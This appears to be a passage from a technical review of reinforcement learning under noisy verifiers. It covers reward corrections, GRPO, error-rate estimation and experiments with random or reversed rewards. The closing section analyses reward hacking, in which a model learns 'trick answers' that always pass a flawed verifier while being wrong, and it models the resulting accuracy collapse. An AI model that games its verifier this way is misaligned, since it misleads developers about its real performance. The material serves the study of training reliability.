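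E[r | R] = a + J × R

To recover R on average, the developer subtracts a from the verdict and divides by J:

corrected reward = (r − a) / J

Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues used this idea in 2013 to train classifiers on mislabelled data. Wang, Liu and Li applied it to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020). Cai and colleagues call it the backward correction.

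With the inspector's error rates of a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass earns 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.286 and a fail earns −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and an incorrect answer earns 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. Both averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

The gap between the two rewards is 1 / J = 1.43, which is also the smallest gap per unit of cost that made the contractor comply. Multiplying the rewards by his cost of 10 gives 12.86 after a pass and −1.43 after a fail, the same payments as in the earlier contract with a fine. Limited liability ruled out that contract because it doesn't allow negative payments, but a training reward can be negative.

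The corrected reward is right only on average, and with a weak verifier a single reward can be far off. If a and b are both 0.45, J is 0.1, so a pass earns 5.5 and a fail earns −4.5. A correct answer earns 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 5. Dividing by J enlarges the noise and the difference between correct and incorrect answers by the same factor, so it doesn't cause this problem. The problem is that the verdicts contain little information, and the developer needs more of them or a better verifier.

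### More than two reward levels

Some verifiers give partial credit. Wang and colleagues describe the errors of such a verifier with a confusion matrix, C, which lists the probability of each report for each true level of reward. Suppose a program that grades mathematical solutions makes these errors:

| True quality and value | Reports "wrong" | Reports "partial" | Reports "correct" | Average raw reward |
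|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Partial (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Correct (1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The grader gives half of all correct solutions no credit, perhaps because it can't parse unusual formats. Partial solutions therefore earn more on average than correct ones, so training on the raw reports would favour them.

The developer needs a reward for each report such that every kind of solution earns its true value on average. If v is the list of true values and w is the list of rewards, she needs Cw = v, so

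w = C⁻¹v

In this example, she should give −0.04 for a report of "wrong", 0.32 for "partial" and 2.46 for "correct". The large reward for "correct" makes up for the 60% of correct solutions that get a lower mark.

This works for any true values if C has an inverse. With two levels, the determinant of C is J, so J must not be zero. With three levels, C can lack an inverse even if the grader's reports differ for every kind of solution. Suppose the reports on partial solutions had the same distribution as an even mixture of the reports on wrong and correct ones. Under any rewards, partial solutions would then earn, on average, halfway between what wrong and correct ones earn. That would suit a developer who valued a partial solution at 0.5, but one who valued it at 0.2 couldn't set rewards to match. The owner couldn't induce compliance for a similar reason, because a mixture of the two disguises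 passed exactly as often as compliance did.

The corrected rewards can become extreme as the determinant approaches zero. Wang and colleagues show that the variance of the corrected rewards is at most M² / det(C)² times the square of the largest true reward, where M is the number of levels. They also prove an upper bound on the number of samples one learning method needs, and this bound grows in proportion to 1 / det(C)². That factor is about 2 for the inspector's error rates, 13 for the grader in the table, and 100 for a pass-or-fail verifier with a J of 0.1.

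Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the variance by mixing the corrected reward with the raw one, which brings back some of the bias. An even mixture would cut the grader's top reward from 2.46 to 1.73. Correct solutions would then earn 0.73 on average, still more than the 0.5 for partial ones.

A developer with a continuous reward has to divide it into intervals before using a matrix. In a task where a program learns to hold a pendulum upright, Wang and colleagues divided the range from −17 to 0 into 17 intervals and treated all rewards within an interval as equal. Narrower intervals lose less detail but require a larger matrix. Because each row must add up to 1, a matrix for 17 intervals has 272 probabilities to estimate, and one for 34 intervals has 1,122.

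*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) replaces the matrix with a second network, the critic, which is trained to predict how likely each interval is to be reported for a given situation and action. The training program then moves each reported reward into the interval with the highest predicted probability. Unlike matrix inversion, which treats each report in isolation, the critic can learn from reports on similar situations.

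One version of the critic requires the number of intervals in advance. Another trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and compares their prediction losses, which rise with the number of intervals and level off at the true number. In simulated robot-control tasks, each version performed best or within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings, while the best earlier method did so in 11 or 12.

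Inverting the true matrix did worse than no correction in two of the four tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest this was partly because the method depends heavily on a scaling factor, which a developer can't tune without seeing the true rewards.

The critic works only if the grader reports the true level more often than any other. The grader in the table reports "wrong" for half of all correct solutions, more often than it reports any other level, so the critic would learn to treat correct solutions as wrong. Matrix inversion would handle this case, but only if the developer already knew the matrix.

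### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues see two practical problems with the backward correction. It needs both error rates, and its rewards vary widely when J is small. They propose a forward correction that uses only b. It multiplies G by b after a pass and by b − 1 after a fail, so the weights in the example are 0.2 and −0.8.

A correct answer gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. An incorrect one gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the update therefore acts only by making incorrect answers less likely. Since G averages zero over all answers, this has the same effect as making correct ones more likely. The average update is J times the one a perfect verifier would produce.

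### Why all three rewards point the same way

Uncorrected verdicts also produce an average update of J times the ideal one. The table compares them with the two corrections.

| Reward | After a pass | After a fail | Average if correct | Average if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward | 1.286 | −0.143 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

Each reward is an affine function of the verdict, meaning that it has the form kr + m for some constants k and m. For the backward correction, k is 1 / J and m is −a / J. For the forward correction, k is 1 and m is −(1 − b). If the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct (class-conditional noise), the average update is

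E[(kr + m)G] = k E[rG] + m E[G] = kJ × E[RG]

The term with m disappears because G averages zero. All three rewards therefore move the parameters in the same direction on average, differing only in step length. The forward correction would have the same average direction with any other number in place of b. With only two reward levels and class-conditional noise, the raw verdicts give the right average direction without correction. The three-level grader needed correction because its raw reports ranked partial solutions above correct ones.

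The constant m does affect how much individual updates vary. Consider a model with a single parameter, which determines how often it answers correctly. If the model is right 10% of the time, the developer needs about 3.5 times as many samples with the backward rewards as with the forward weights to estimate the direction equally well. If the model is right 90% of the time, she needs nearly five times as many with the forward weights as with the backward rewards. So which correction is less noisy depends on how hard the questions are. Many training programs subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward of the other answers to the same question, and this removes m.

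Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, usually removes k as well. It scores several answers to the same question, subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the rewards' standard deviation. If three of eight answers pass, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail −0.77 with any of the three rewards, so the corrections have no effect.

Cai and colleagues therefore skip this standardisation and use their corrected values directly in the update. In the forward correction, they also do not subtract the group average, because that would turn the weights back into ordinary relative rewards. Comparing either correction with standard GRPO therefore tests the new values and the missing standardisation together. The value of b can still affect this training because the program limits how far one update can change an answer's probability, and the limit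 works differently for positive and negative weights.

### When the size of the reward matters

When the objective contains other terms, the scale of the reward affects which model is best as well as the step length. Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best model's odds of a correct answer are then the original odds multiplied by exp(D / β), where D is the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose β is 0.25 and the original model is right 20% of the time. A perfect verifier, with a D of 1, would raise this to 93%, while raw verdicts, with a D of 0.7, would raise it only to 80%. The developer can still reach 93% with raw verdicts by lowering β to 0.175, or can use the backward correction instead.

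A length penalty can have the same effect as the cost in the contractor's case. Suppose a careful solution is always right and a guess is always wrong, but the penalty lowers the careful solution's reward by 0.8 more than the guess's. With a perfect verifier, the careful solution earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 more than the guess. With raw verdicts, the average difference is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so training favours guessing. The backward correction restores the average difference to 0.2. The forward weights have the same gap as the raw verdicts, so the developer would have to divide them by J, which also requires knowing both error rates.

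Scale also matters when error rates differ between tasks. Suppose a model trains on equal numbers of mathematics questions, for which J is 0.7, and essays, for which J is 0.3. An update raises the share of good essays by 10 percentage points and lowers the share of correct mathematics answers by 5. If the two tasks are equally important, this is an improvement. But with raw verdicts as the reward, the update scores 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so training discourages it. If the developer corrects each task's reward with that task's error rates, the update scores 10 − 5 = 5.

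These repairs all assume class-conditional noise. If a verifier's errors also depend on other features of an answer, such as its opening phrase, they can change the direction of the update, and dividing by J won't correct it. A later section covers such errors.

### Paying forecasters against a noisy outcome

The backward correction can also determine what to pay a person for a forecast. Suppose a company wants an honest estimate of the probability of an event and will later learn the outcome. It can use a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected payment for reporting what he believes. One such rule is the Brier score, 1 − (q − y)², where q is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

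Now suppose the company gets only a noisy report, which misses 20% of events and gives a false positive in 10% of cases without an event. A forecaster who believes the probability of an event is 0.7 expects a positive report with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If the company scores him against the report, he does best to forecast 0.59. The noise distorts his forecast, even though it left the direction of training unchanged, because he can adjust his answer by any amount.

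Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove this distortion by correcting the score. Let S₁ be the score a forecast would earn if the event happened, and S₀ the score if it didn't. The company pays

[(1 − a)S₁ − bS₀] / J after a positive report

[(1 − b)S₀ − aS₁] / J after a negative report

For a forecast of 0.7, S₁ is 0.91 and S₀ is 0.51, so the payments are 1.02 and 0.45. On average, the forecaster earns 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. He would earn the same if the company knew the outcome, so he does best to report 0.7. If he forecasts the event with certainty, S₁ is 1 and S₀ is 0, and the formula gives 1.286 and −0.143, the same as the corrected training rewards.

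The forecaster must be risk-neutral, as scoring rules generally require. His private information must also not help predict the report's errors once the outcome is known. Otherwise he could earn more by predicting the errors.

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) contrasts surrogate scoring rules with proxy scoring rules, which apply an ordinary scoring rule directly to an estimate of the outcome. Proxy rules need an unbiased estimate, while surrogate rules can use a biased one if its error rates are known. *Replication Markets* (2020) reports a practical test of surrogate scoring on forecasting questions that would never be resolved.

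### Estimating the error rates

How accurately the principal must know the error rates depends on what she uses them for. Suppose she overestimates both by 0.1 and uses a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. In training, correct answers would then earn 1.4 more than incorrect ones on average, instead of 1. The verdicts would still push the model in the right direction, but they would carry too much weight relative to any penalties. If she made the same mistake in the payment formula, the forecaster who believes 0.7 would do best to report 0.78.

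If a question never resolves, the company has no outcomes to check its error rates against. Liu, Wang and Chen turn another forecaster's prediction into a noisy report by drawing a 1 with the probability he stated. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to work out the error rates of such reports from how often they agree with each other.

For example, suppose events happen 60% of the time and reports have independent errors with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. A single report is positive with probability 0.52, two reports on the same question are both positive with probability 0.388, and three are all positive with probability 0.308:

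0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.388

0.6 × 0.8³ + 0.4 × 0.1³ = 0.308

The company observes only the totals on the right, but these narrow the possibilities to two. One is the true case, and the other is its reverse, in which events happen 40% of the time and most reports are wrong. The company can tell which is true if it knows whether events happen more than half the time.

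The method relies on the reports' errors being independent. Reports that share errors agree more often, which makes them look more accurate than they are. Three reports that always agreed would appear perfect. The language-model judges in the studies by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues often made the same mistakes, so the method would underestimate their error rates.

Wang and colleagues instead compare repeated reports on the same action in the same situation. They treat the most common report as the true reward and count how often the others differ from it. This works only if the true reward is the same every time, because differing reports could otherwise come from either a change in the reward or a verifier error. The verifier's mistakes also have to vary. A string-matching checker that wrongly rejects "0.5" once will reject it every time, so it would appear to make no errors.

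A better verifier can catch such fixed mistakes if the developer uses it to recheck some of the answers. Cai and colleagues took their rewards from a fast rule-based checker and rechecked a random 10% of its fails with TinyV, a small language model. Dividing the number of fails that TinyV overturned by 0.1 gave an estimate, N, of the total number of false fails. They then estimated b as

N / (N + number of passes)

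The denominator should be the number of correct answers, so the formula assumes that almost every answer that passes is correct. Cai and colleagues re-estimated the error rate at each update because it can change as the model does. To smooth out chance variation, they gave the new estimate a weight of 0.1 and the running average a weight of 0.9.

Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct, b is 0.2 and the checker makes no false passes. It passes 400 answers and fails 600. If the developer rechecks 60 of the fails, she should find about 10 that were correct, so N is 100 and her estimate of b is 100 / 500 = 0.2. The next table shows her average estimate if one of the verifiers also passed some incorrect answers. The true value of b is 0.2 throughout.

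| Share of answers that are correct | No false passes | Checker passes 10% of incorrect answers | Rechecking passes 5% of incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

On hard questions, incorrect answers are so common that a small false pass rate in either verifier can ruin the estimate. The developer can correct for the checker's false passes by rechecking a sample of its passes too. This also gives her the estimate of a that she needs for the backward correction. To find the second verifier's error rates, she has to test it on answers she already knows to be correct or incorrect.

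## Random verifier errors in the training of language models

Most experiments on random verifier errors use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method that cancelled the reward corrections in the previous section.

### How GRPO rescales rewards

GRPO turns each answer's reward into an advantage by subtracting the average reward of its group, often eight answers to the same question, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

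Many versions also limit the update in two ways. Clipping ignores any further push on a token (a word or part of a word) once the token's probability has moved in that direction by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. The KL penalty, described in the previous section, discourages moving away from the original model.

The corrections cancel because each one replaces every reward r with kr + m, where k is positive. The group's average r̄ becomes kr̄ + m and its standard deviation s becomes ks, so every advantage stays the same:

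(kr + m − kr̄ − m) / (ks) = (r − r̄) / s

The owner could make up for a weak inspector by widening the contractor's reward gap to c / J. The developer can't do this with pass-or-fail rewards in GRPO, because GRPO divides by s, so a gap of 100 has the same effect as a gap of 1. If a share q of the answers pass, the advantages of a pass and a fail differ by 1 / √(q(1 − q)), whatever the reward gap. The gap still matters if the total reward includes something else, such as a length penalty. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by s, so a wider gap lengthens the step without changing its average direction.

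If the answers in a group all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Random verifier errors give many of these groups a mix of passes and failures. When eight answers are all wrong and the false pass rate is 0.1, at least one of them passes 57% of the time. If exactly one passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The effects of these errors cancel out over many groups, because each of the eight answers is equally likely to be passed by mistake, but they make individual updates less reliable.

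### The sign and size of J

Rad and colleagues worked out the average effect of random verifier errors on GRPO. In their simplest model, each answer is either right or wrong, and the language model answers a question wrongly with probability p. The verifier then passes a share q = (1 − b) − Jp of the answers.

Correct answers earn an average reward of 1 − b and wrong ones earn a, a difference of J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), so the average advantage is J / σ(p) higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

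Let z be the log-odds of a wrong answer, and suppose training can change only this number. A small increase in z raises the log-probability of a wrong answer by 1 − p times the increase and lowers that of a correct answer by p times the increase. When we weight these effects by how often each kind of answer occurs, the average push on z is −p(1 − p)J / σ(p). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate of η, p therefore changes at the rate

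dp/dt = −η (J / σ(p)) p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong answers become rarer if J is positive, stay equally common on average if J is zero, and eventually dominate if J is negative. A developer who knew that J was negative could reverse the rewards, as the owner did with an inverted inspector.

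The size of J affects the speed of training. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as with a perfect verifier. This estimate is rough because σ(p) also depends on the error rates. The table gives the training time the equation predicts, as a multiple of the time with a perfect verifier.

| False pass rate | False fail rate | J | From 20% to 50% correct | From 50% to 80% correct |
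|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

At a J of 0.3, a model that is usually wrong learns faster if all the verifier's errors are false fails. Only correct answers then pass, so each pass is rare and stands out from its group. Once the model is usually right, it learns faster if all the errors are false passes, because only wrong answers then fail and each fail stands out.

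Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, noise delays learning but doesn't change where it ends ("rate, not fate"). The derivation assumes no KL penalty, small updates, a model that sometimes answers correctly, and verifier errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct. If the error rates change during training, the equation describes only the current direction.

A fuller version of the model allows several correct and several incorrect methods. When J is positive, the correct method that was most common at the start eventually replaces the other correct ones, even with a perfect verifier. First-attempt accuracy can therefore rise while the language model's methods become less varied.

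### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, checked each program with unit tests, and randomly reversed the test verdicts with chosen probabilities. For each setting, they did five training runs of 1,410 updates, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

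| J | False pass rate | False fail rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. But the last result is much worse than the equation suggests, since a J of −0.1 should push the model only slowly in the wrong direction. As a partial explanation, Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it wrote longer answers that ran into the length limit. The training software gave such answers no reward, which would have added false fails and lowered J further.

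The experiment is weaker evidence about the accuracy that training eventually reaches. Accuracy was rising in all the runs with positive J, but the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped. It would take much longer runs to find out whether they catch up.

### Which error does more damage

With J at 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when the verifier's only errors during training were false fails, and 14.6% when they were false passes. In their October 2026 review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi cite this experiment when they conclude that false passes harm training more than false fails at the same J.

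Rad and colleagues link the difference to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formulas imply a difference in the opposite direction. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false fails but only to 1/t with them, so false fails should do more damage in the end.

The equation gives a better explanation when applied to the start of training. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the model should learn about 2.3 times as fast with only false fails as with only false passes. This fits the experiment, although 12.8% is an average over easy and hard problems and the equation applies to each problem separately.

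*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the opposite asymmetry, with accuracy falling faster as false fails increased than as false passes increased. The study trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

Both results could be right if the models in the GSM8K study answered most questions correctly for much of their training, because false fails then slow learning more than false passes do. The two experiments also differ in model size and subject, so this explanation is a conjecture. A developer could test it in one experiment by sorting questions by difficulty and comparing how the two errors affect learning in each group. If the explanation holds, a strict verifier would be better for hard questions and a lenient one for easy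 questions.

The GSM8K study also varied the number of answers per question. Extra answers brought sharply diminishing returns and didn't close the gap caused by noise, so the study concludes that computing power can't replace a good verifier. This finding contradicts Rad and colleagues' suggestion that more answers would speed up training, but it doesn't show whether more updates would close the gap. The number of answers doesn't appear in the equation. Extra answers make each update less random without lengthening the average step, so a slow learner would still need more updates.

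### When errors average out

Training can tolerate random verifier errors because it combines many verdicts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) contrasts this with using a verifier to choose the best of several finished answers. In that case, a single error can decide the result because the developer keeps only the top-ranked answer.

Averaging within a group works best when errors on different answers are independent, but *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they are. Answers to the same question tend to have the same form, so a checker that can't parse that form will reject many of them together. Gupta and Joshi report an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight answers to the same question, although they note that the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

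Correlated false fails have a different effect from independent ones. If the checker rejects every correct answer to a question, all the answers fail and GRPO makes no update from that question. The model loses a chance to learn but isn't pushed in a wrong direction.

### Results with corrected rewards

Cai and colleagues tried the backward and forward corrections on four models: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the models on mathematics problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. In the main experiment with artificial noise, the false pass rate was 0.1 and the false fail rate was 0.2, the same rates as the inspector's. Both corrections gave better results than uncorrected training and came close to training with true rewards.

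They also compared four reward methods without adding noise. One used a fast rule-based checker and another used a language model as judge. A third, called appeals, had TinyV recheck a sample of the failed answers and gave credit to those it accepted. The fourth also used these rechecks to estimate the false fail rate for the forward correction. The table gives average first-attempt accuracy across the six benchmarks.

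| Model | Untrained | Rule | Judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The corrected method beat the rule-based reward by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The gains were less consistent when a model had eight attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer. On this measure, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 42.4% with the correction and 42.6% with the rule-based reward, and Llama also did slightly worse with the correction. The other two models did better with it.

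### Where the gain comes from

As the previous section showed, the corrections don't change the average direction of the plain policy gradient when errors depend only on correctness, so the gain must come from some other difference between the training methods.

Appeals alone repaired some false fails but did worse than the rule-based reward on three of the four models. Adding the forward correction to the same kind of appeals raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points, so better information about the answers doesn't explain the gain.

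The estimated false fail rate doesn't seem to matter much either. When the true rate was 0.2, Cai and colleagues set the forward correction's estimate to values between 0.1 and 0.3, and its accuracy hardly changed. They present this as evidence of robustness, but we would also expect it if any constant near 0.2 worked about as well as the true rate.

Another experiment suggests that the update rule itself matters. Cai and colleagues set the false pass rate at 0.2 and the false fail rate at 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others. J was positive for both groups, yet uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. Neither correction adjusted for the answer format, so the bias it created remained.

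A likely explanation is that the corrected methods don't divide by each group's standard deviation. In standard GRPO, a lone pass among eight answers gets 2.65 times the advantage of a pass in an evenly split group. Subtracting only the average reduces the ratio to 1.75. Standard GRPO therefore gives extra weight to groups with a lone pass, and with a noisy verifier, many of those passes are false.

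With the forward correction, the model also learns from groups that have no effect on the reward signal in standard GRPO. If the estimated false fail rate is 0.2 and all eight answers in a group fail, each gets a weight of −0.8 instead of an advantage of zero. A larger reward gap is a less likely explanation because Cai and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This largely cancels the effect of multiplying all rewards by a constant, but not the effect of changing their size relative to the KL penalty.

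El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimated a reward model's error rates and corrected for them, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on programming. In a test with artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction did better than the same model trained without noise. This is a similar puzzle, because a correction that only removed noise shouldn't do better than noise-free training. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that theirs may also act as regularisation, restraining training in a way that happens to help.

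To isolate the effect of the correction, a developer could train on raw verdicts with the same update rule and subtract an arbitrary constant, such as one half, instead of the estimated rate. If this worked just as well, she could leave out the estimate. Testing the new update rule with a perfect verifier would also show how much it helps when there is no noise to correct.

### Why some studies find little harm and others a lot

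Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. It therefore made 95% of the improvement it made without noise, even though J was only 0.2. They also report that random errors lowered the scores of El Mansouri and colleagues' models by as little as 0.2 points and as much as 30.7.

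They attribute much of this difference to the training set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and without clipping. A fixed training length alone can make slower learning result in lower final accuracy. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, for example, the noisy runs were less accurate than the noise-free runs after the same number of updates.

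In a short test that Gupta and Joshi cite, restoring clipping raised the accuracy of El Mansouri and colleagues' uncorrected noisy training by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues calculated that clipping hardly changes the average path when each update is small, so the gain suggests that El Mansouri and colleagues' updates were too large for that calculation to apply.

The KL penalty can cause a loss that longer training won't repair. El Mansouri and colleagues derive the accuracy at which the reward and the penalty balance. If the penalty has strength β, the odds of a correct answer settle at the original odds multiplied by

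exp(J / (βσ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the final accuracy. Suppose a model starts at 20% accuracy and β is 1. With a perfect verifier, its accuracy settles at about 68%. With the inspector's error rates, it settles at about 50%. Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they add the penalty to their own model.

El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that training with noise can't reach the clean result however long it lasts, but this is true only if β stays fixed. As with plain policy gradients, the developer can make up for the noise, here by lowering β to 0.66 in this example, though the weaker penalty also leaves the model freer to change in other ways. A very weak penalty has little effect in this formula, so with the β of 0.001 that Cai and colleagues used, accuracy would settle near 100% with or without noise.

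The effect of errors also depends on whether they reverse whole groups of verdicts or individual ones. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Plesner, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. J is 0.7 with 15% of groups reversed and 0.8 with 10% of verdicts reversed, so by that measure the group reversals should have done more harm. One possible reason they did less is that a unanimous group stays unanimous when all its rewards are reversed, so it still gives GRPO no learning signal, while reversing individual verdicts creates false differences between equally good answers.

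These factors don't explain every failure. In Lv's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, uncorrected noise also damaged abilities outside mathematics: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. With the backward correction, it was 73.8%. The equation can't predict such side effects because it covers only the probability of a correct answer to a training question.

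### The dispute over random rewards

A reward that ignores the answer has a J of zero, so it shouldn't improve a model on average. Yet Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

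One explanation for why random rewards can improve a model is that clipping favours what the model already does. Suppose clipping blocks further change in the same direction once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. If a token starts with a probability of 0.9, clipping never blocks increases, because the probability can't exceed 1, but it does block further decreases once the probability falls below 0.72. Random changes that would otherwise cancel out can then make common tokens more common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style resembling computer code, and the random rewards may have strengthened this habit. Critics reply that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and that some other strong models also improve with random rewards.

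Another explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training might then help it recall memorised answers, even if the rewards contained no information.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation on newly created calculation problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, but its training was unstable with random ones. With inverted rewards its performance quickly collapsed, as expected when J is negative. The results fit the memorisation account, but they don't rule out an effect of clipping, because strengthening a model's existing habits may help on some kinds of problems and not others.

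The dispute affects how we should interpret the other experiments. If a model can gain 21 points from random rewards, a good score after training on noisy rewards doesn't prove that it learned from the correct verdicts. Experiments therefore need a comparison run with a J of zero. Rad and colleagues included one, and it gained only 0.6 points.

### How narrow the evidence is

In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family. The trained models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several central results come from a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge. The few results from Llama models are a reason for caution because they include both the collapse when 30% of rewards were reversed and the loss of general ability.

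Memorisation could also affect Cai and colleagues' results, because two of their four models belong to the Qwen2.5-Math family and their benchmarks include MATH-500. AIME 2025 is a better check because it took place after those models were released. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 10.7% on it when trained with the appeals and forward correction, and 5.6% when trained with the rule-based reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.6% and 13.5% respectively, a difference smaller than the reported margins of error.

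## Verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger

The reward corrections and the equation in which J sets the direction of learning both assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Real verifiers often pass some kinds of wrong answer at much higher rates than others. If the difference depends on a feature that the model can learn to produce, such as a phrase or a format, the verifier has an exploitable false pass.

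Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 79% are ordinary mistakes and 1% are trick answers, which are wrong but always pass because of a feature they share. Ordinary mistakes pass 9% of the time and correct answers 80% of the time. The average false pass rate is about 10% and the false fail rate is 20%, the same as the inspector's. The developer trains the model in rounds, and in each new round the model's answers have the same mix as those that passed in the previous round.

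| Round | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Trick answers | False pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 89% | 4% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 20 | 19% | 0% | 81% | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 30 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 1.00 | −0.20 |

Accuracy peaks at 91% in the third round and then collapses, although the verifier doesn't change. The average false pass rate rises because ordinary mistakes disappear and the only wrong answers left are trick answers. A developer who measured J before training would expect steady improvement, and the first three rounds would seem to confirm it.

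The decline also depends on the verifier failing some correct answers. Trick answers always pass and correct ones pass only 80% of the time, so the share of trick answers grows in every round. If correct answers always passed too, the ratio of correct to trick answers would stay at its original 20 to 1, and accuracy would level off at 95%.

The contractor's cheap disguise was a similar option. It passed inspection so often that only a very large bonus could make him comply. This comparison is our own, and it is imperfect because training can't reinforce a trick until the model has sampled it.

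Correcting the reward for the average error rates doesn't solve the problem. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the backward correction gives trick answers an average reward of 1.29 and correct answers 1. If the developer updates her estimate to a = 1 after ten rounds, the correction gives 0 for a pass and 5 for a fail. Correct answers then average 1 and trick answers 0, as she intended, but ordinary mistakes average 4.55. Cai and colleagues acknowledge in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that their corrections leave some bias when a verifier's errors depend on the content of the answer.

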